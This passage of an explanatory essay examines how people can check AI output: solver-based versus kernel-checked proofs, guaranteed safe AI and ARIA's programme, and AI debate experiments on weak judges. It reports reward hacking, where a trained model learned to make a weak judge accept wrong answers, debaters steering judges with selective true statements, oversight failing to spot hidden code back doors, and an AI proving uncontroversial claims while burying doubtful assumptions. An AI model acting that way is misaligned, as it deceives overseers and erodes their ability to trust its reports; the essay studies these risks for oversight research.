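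Unlike Lean's users, Dafny's users have to trust the search itself, including every shortcut that makes the solver, Z3, fast. They also have to trust the translation into formulas for Z3, which goes through another tool called Boogie. Some solvers can write out a proof for a small checker to verify, which would remove much of the need for this extra trust, but solvers usually return an answer without a proof.

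Fonseca and colleagues found a bug that made IronFleet's build tool approve any program, even one that asserted something false, when the solver crashed. The tool read Dafny's summary, which reported no errors, and stopped before the next message, which reported the crash. A crash during the search for a Lean proof can't cause a false approval by someone who checks an exported proof, because there would be no finished proof to check.

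The seL4 developers used Isabelle, which has a small proof-checking kernel, to prove that seL4's C code is correct. For the step from C to machine code they also used two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which they say don't provide the same level of assurance as Isabelle.

Solvers are popular because they save people a lot of work. They save models work too, which is one reason the models did better in Dafny than in Lean. But this advantage may be disappearing. When Ma and colleagues supplied the specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 95.0 and 94.0 per cent of the issues with two solver-based tools, and on 93.6 per cent in Lean, where it had to write the proofs itself. If AI systems can write full proofs this reliably, there is less reason to rely on a solver's unchecked result.

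### What changes when the theorem is about a program?

A kernel can check the steps of a proof about software as reliably as it checks those of a proof in mathematics. But the statement being proved is usually much harder for a person to check than in mathematics. For the Riemann Hypothesis, a number theorist could read a six-line statement instead of a 17-million-line proof. In Xie and colleagues' benchmark, the median program has 33 lines of code and 26 lines of specification, so reading the specification instead of the code saves little.

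Machine-checked proof saves more work when a program has a simple purpose and a complicated method. The theorem that lean-zip's decompression recovers the original data takes only a few lines to state. But a short statement can leave a lot out. A compressor that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would also satisfy that theorem. Other theorems have to establish that lean-zip follows the compression format.

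Software specifications also change more often than mathematical statements such as the Riemann Hypothesis. Each of the 500 issues that Ma and colleagues studied called for a change in what some program does, so somebody had to write a new specification or revise an old one. Far fewer people will read any of these specifications than have used Mathlib's definitions, so a mistake in one is less likely to be noticed.

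A program's specification must also describe the code it depends on. In one of the issues, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The corrected code calls an older function that selects points from a curve, and proving that function correct, along with everything it calls, would have been too much work. Ma and colleagues therefore added an axiom that, with a certain setting, the function returns every point in the original order. They tested their axioms on large numbers of inputs, but testing can't rule out an exception. The verified code was also only a model of the Python fix, so AI judges had to decide whether the two matched. The same gap exists between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, but here people run the Python code, which the kernel never checked.

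In mathematics, an audit of the axioms that proofs depend on can yield the same three for almost every theorem. A proof about useful software nearly always rests on further assumptions about other code, the network or the machine, and these differ between projects. Someone has to check whether each assumption holds for the system people will use.

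## Can superhuman output outside mathematics and software be checked in the same way?

Someone who could never have proved the Riemann Hypothesis can still check a formal proof of it by running a kernel. Whether a step follows the kernel's rules doesn't depend on who wrote it, so if the kernel is sound, an accepted proof is equally good evidence whether it came from a careful professor, a far more capable machine, or a deceptive machine.

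People will want the same protection when AI systems surpass them in other fields. It requires three things:

- someone can state the claim in a formal language;
- people can read the statement, along with the definitions and assumptions behind it, and judge whether it says what they want to know;
- a proof of the statement exists, and someone can find it.

Better AI mainly helps with finding proofs, and outside mathematics that is often not the main obstacle.

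### A drug, a forecast and a flight plan

Suppose an AI system designs a drug and claims that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will suffer serious liver damage. Doctors can define the damage by a blood test, and a short, readable formal statement of the claim can treat the test result as a function from patients to numbers. But proving the statement would require axioms about human biology, and nobody knows enough biology to write them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

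Researchers therefore have to test the drug on people. If 3,000 patients take it and none suffers the damage, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Like a kernel's check, the result of a well-run trial doesn't depend on how clever or honest the drug's designer was. But a trial is far slower, and its result applies only to patients like those who took part.

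Checking a policy forecast fails at an earlier step, because people can't judge the formal statement to be proved. Take the claim that a tax cut will leave unemployment half a percentage point lower in three years than it would otherwise be. This compares the future with one that will never happen, so it has a formal meaning only relative to a model of how the economy responds to taxes. Proving what a given model predicts is just a calculation, but people also have to judge whether the model describes the economy. They could easily read a model with three equations, but few would believe it. If an AI system wrote a believable model with a million lines, people would be no better at judging the model than at judging the forecast.

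The third example is a plan for a fleet of delivery drones, with the claim that it will harm nobody. Nobody can state this claim formally as it stands, because people disagree about what counts as harm, which might include constant noise. The operator could instead claim that no drone will come within five metres of a person. Engineers already write formal models by hand for some controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, so they might well prove this narrower claim, given assumptions about wind and sensors. The proof would be useful, but it would not cover noise.

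### Attempts to bring the world into the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are much more optimistic in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to set formal limits on what AI may do. Even an AI system that nobody understands would then have to supply a proof that each action it recommended was safe. They call this the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly anything a person can).

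Dalrymple and colleagues turned the idea into a framework called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the drones, the world model would cover how drones, wind and pedestrians move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision to one in a million per flight. As with a kernel's check, no one would need to understand the AI system itself to rely on the guarantee.

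The framework ranks world models by how much safety they could provide. An opaque simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved faithful to the laws of physics rank higher still. The levels can differ within one system, so the model of the drones' motors might rank much higher than the model of the pedestrians.

For Dalrymple and colleagues, the model can allow a set of pedestrian behaviours, such as stepping in any direction at up to a certain speed, without predicting what each pedestrian will do. The verifier must then show that the drone is safe for all of those behaviours. This makes the drone more cautious. If the set includes pedestrians jumping three metres into the air, for example, the drone may have to stay on the ground to be provably safe.

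They also give a simple way to allow for a wrong model. If someone has proved that a plan is safe for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the plan should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but 37 per cent for 1,000. A long plan therefore needs an extremely accurate model, even with a valid proof.

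The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its web page. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. It wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

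ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025 David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a competition for machine-learning teams because, he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the teams to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

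Results outside software are still preliminary. ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with companies on applications. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a real supply chain. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA says it changed course because AI was advancing quickly, not because physical modelling had failed.

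One promising approach is to use certificates, which could provide some of the assurance for machines that formal proofs provide for theorems. A Lyapunov function, for example, assigns a number to each state of a system, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system will settle there. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, an AI system might search for such a function, and a small program would check it. According to Ammann, checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one. However, the checker still needs equations for the grid, and it can't verify that they describe the real one.

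### How strong are the objections?

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He points out that developers of self-driving cars have every reason to want a proof that their cars won't crash, but none has one. They verify some of the software, and the models it uses are rough approximations of the road.

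Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed guaranteed safe AI, which doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right but concedes much of Dickson's point, because a probability calculated from a model is only as accurate as the model. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark said that selling AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is for drugs, but drug companies get their bounds from trials rather than proofs.

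Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate or that people will be able to read it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make a model safe to use, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, and cites research in which AI systems learned models whose error researchers could measure.

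Scale is a harder problem. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus would not harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared proposals for such proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

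A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, because the actual proposal was for DNA-making machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Comparing an order with a list of known sequences doesn't require simulating anybody. That safeguard would still be useful, but the list wouldn't include a virus that an AI system had just invented, which is the case where people would most need a proof.

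Other harms are hard to define. Dickson's example is misinformation, which can consist of a genuine photograph shown in a misleading context. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing vague terms with measurable proxies, or using a neural network to identify instances of the harm. The network would then be a grader with its own error rate, and the proof would show only that the AI's output passes the grader. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a sceptic asked how anyone could put safe limits on human psychology to prove that a chatbot won't exploit it. Allowing for every possible reaction doesn't help, because if any message might lead a person to do something terrible, the model would rule out every message.

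Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem and suggests adapting methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

An older objection is easier to answer. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

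The critics are right that proofs about people, economies and new diseases are a long way off. They have a weaker case against narrow guarantees for engineered systems, where people can write down both the rules and the unwanted outcome. Hatfield-Dodds himself supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

### Can a debate replace a proof?

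If nobody can write a formal proof of a claim, people have to judge the argument for it, as they do with a prose proof. One proposal is to have a second AI system argue against the claim, so that the judge has to settle only the points on which the two systems disagree.

For example, one system claims that 1,048,576 invoices add up to £50 million, and a judge has no time to add them. An opponent says the total is wrong. The first system must then give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to £50 million. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and the opponent points to it. The first system splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge has checked a sum of over a million numbers by doing 20 additions and reading that invoice.

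Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play optimally (as summarised in *The Oversight Game*, 2025). PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that the judge needs to look at very little of the debate. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a few.

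The honest side may be unable to argue optimally, because it may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a system falsely claims that a very large number is prime. To support this, it divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both sides that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But finding out which one means finding a factor, which can be so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

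*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each part is true, and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then chooses a part and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they break that part down in turn until a person can judge what remains. If one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice has little to gain by betting against him, because she doesn't know which of his estimates is too high.

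The main theorem compares the payoffs for honest and dishonest provers. Let *ρ* measure how fragile the argument is. If each part of the argument is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*.

- An honest Alice who can answer every part, and whose argument is stable in this sense, can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.
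- For any strategy that Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most *P*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*. Here *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and *η* is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

A prover who is often wrong gets a lower payoff than an honest one could, so training provers to maximise it should favour correct answers. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts.

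The stability condition suits arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives *ρ* = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 parts fails has *ρ* = 1,000, and the guaranteed payoff becomes tiny. Long mathematical proofs usually have this structure, so debate is weakest for the kind of argument that a kernel checks best.

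The theorem itself has an ordinary prose proof. The first definition of stability, in an earlier preprint, was wrong, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

Unlike a kernel, debate also needs an opponent with the ability and motive to challenge the author. The honest side must know the answers too. If no one has tested a drug, neither debater knows whether it damages the liver, and the judge cannot find out from their arguments.

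Even a correct verdict may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win while selecting accurate or nearly accurate statements to influence the judge's beliefs about something else. A small bias in each round can add up over a long debate.

### Do weak judges pick the right side?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and then two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending a different statement. Participants chose correctly 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. When a single model argued for one of the statements, which researchers call consultancy, accuracy went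 from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement from debate is encouraging, but it left the judges only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, at 65.3 per cent. When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though this may have been due to chance.

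Consultancy is how most people use AI, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. The paper adds that in earlier experiments, many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied programming and logic problems whose answers they could check. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table compares this setup with one in which the proposer argues alone. The score is the average of how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

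| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

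Debate helped in the three of five pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern would hold where nobody can check the answers.

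A judge may also do better if the two models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent.

Google DeepMind has tested debate as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed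 about 45 per cent of the gap between those two results. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer critiques.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled a chain in which each trusted AI system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. The gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw was 400 Elo points, which in chess means that the stronger player should score about ten points out of every eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, but 10.0 per cent of the time when the overseer had to find a back door hidden in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

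A weak judge with a good critic is therefore better than a weak judge alone, but far less reliable than a kernel. In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answers or could compute them. People would need debate most for questions whose answers nobody knows or can compute.

### When only part of a case has a proof

Many important claims will rest on a mixture of proof, measurement and judgement. For example, the engineers of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to show that its onboard software would not fail because of certain internal bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in these missions to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. The proof was worth having, but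 calling the lander "formally verified" would not have justified expecting a safe landing.

The same arithmetic applies to the drones. Suppose the operator has a proof that they will stay five metres from people, and estimates the remaining risks for a flight as follows:

| What could be wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepted a bad proof | 0.01% |
| The position sensors are less accurate than the proof assumes | 2% |
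| The wind is stronger than the model allows | 5% |

These add up to a risk of at most about 7 per cent that the guarantee doesn't hold. A perfect checker would reduce this by only 0.01 percentage points, while a better wind model could reduce it by several points. Yet a report on the plan might well emphasise the proof, because it is the most impressive part.

An AI system that chooses what to prove could make this worse. It could supply correct proofs of things nobody doubted and state the doubtful assumption only in prose. Even if each statement were true, the reader would still be too confident. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release has already shown how easily people can take a proof of one claim as support for another printed beside it.

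A reader can guard against this by asking for a list of every claim the conclusion needs, each marked as proved, tested or merely argued for. A critic, human or AI, can then concentrate on the unproved claims. The kernel checks the long deductions, where critics tend to miss errors, but it can't assess the assumptions, so the critic does that.

Some assumptions can also be checked while the system is running. The guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, and monitoring can show when it stops matching. If the wind rises above the speed that the proof allows for, the operator can land the drones. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although one critic of guaranteed safe AI, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, thought a real guarantee would make it pointless.
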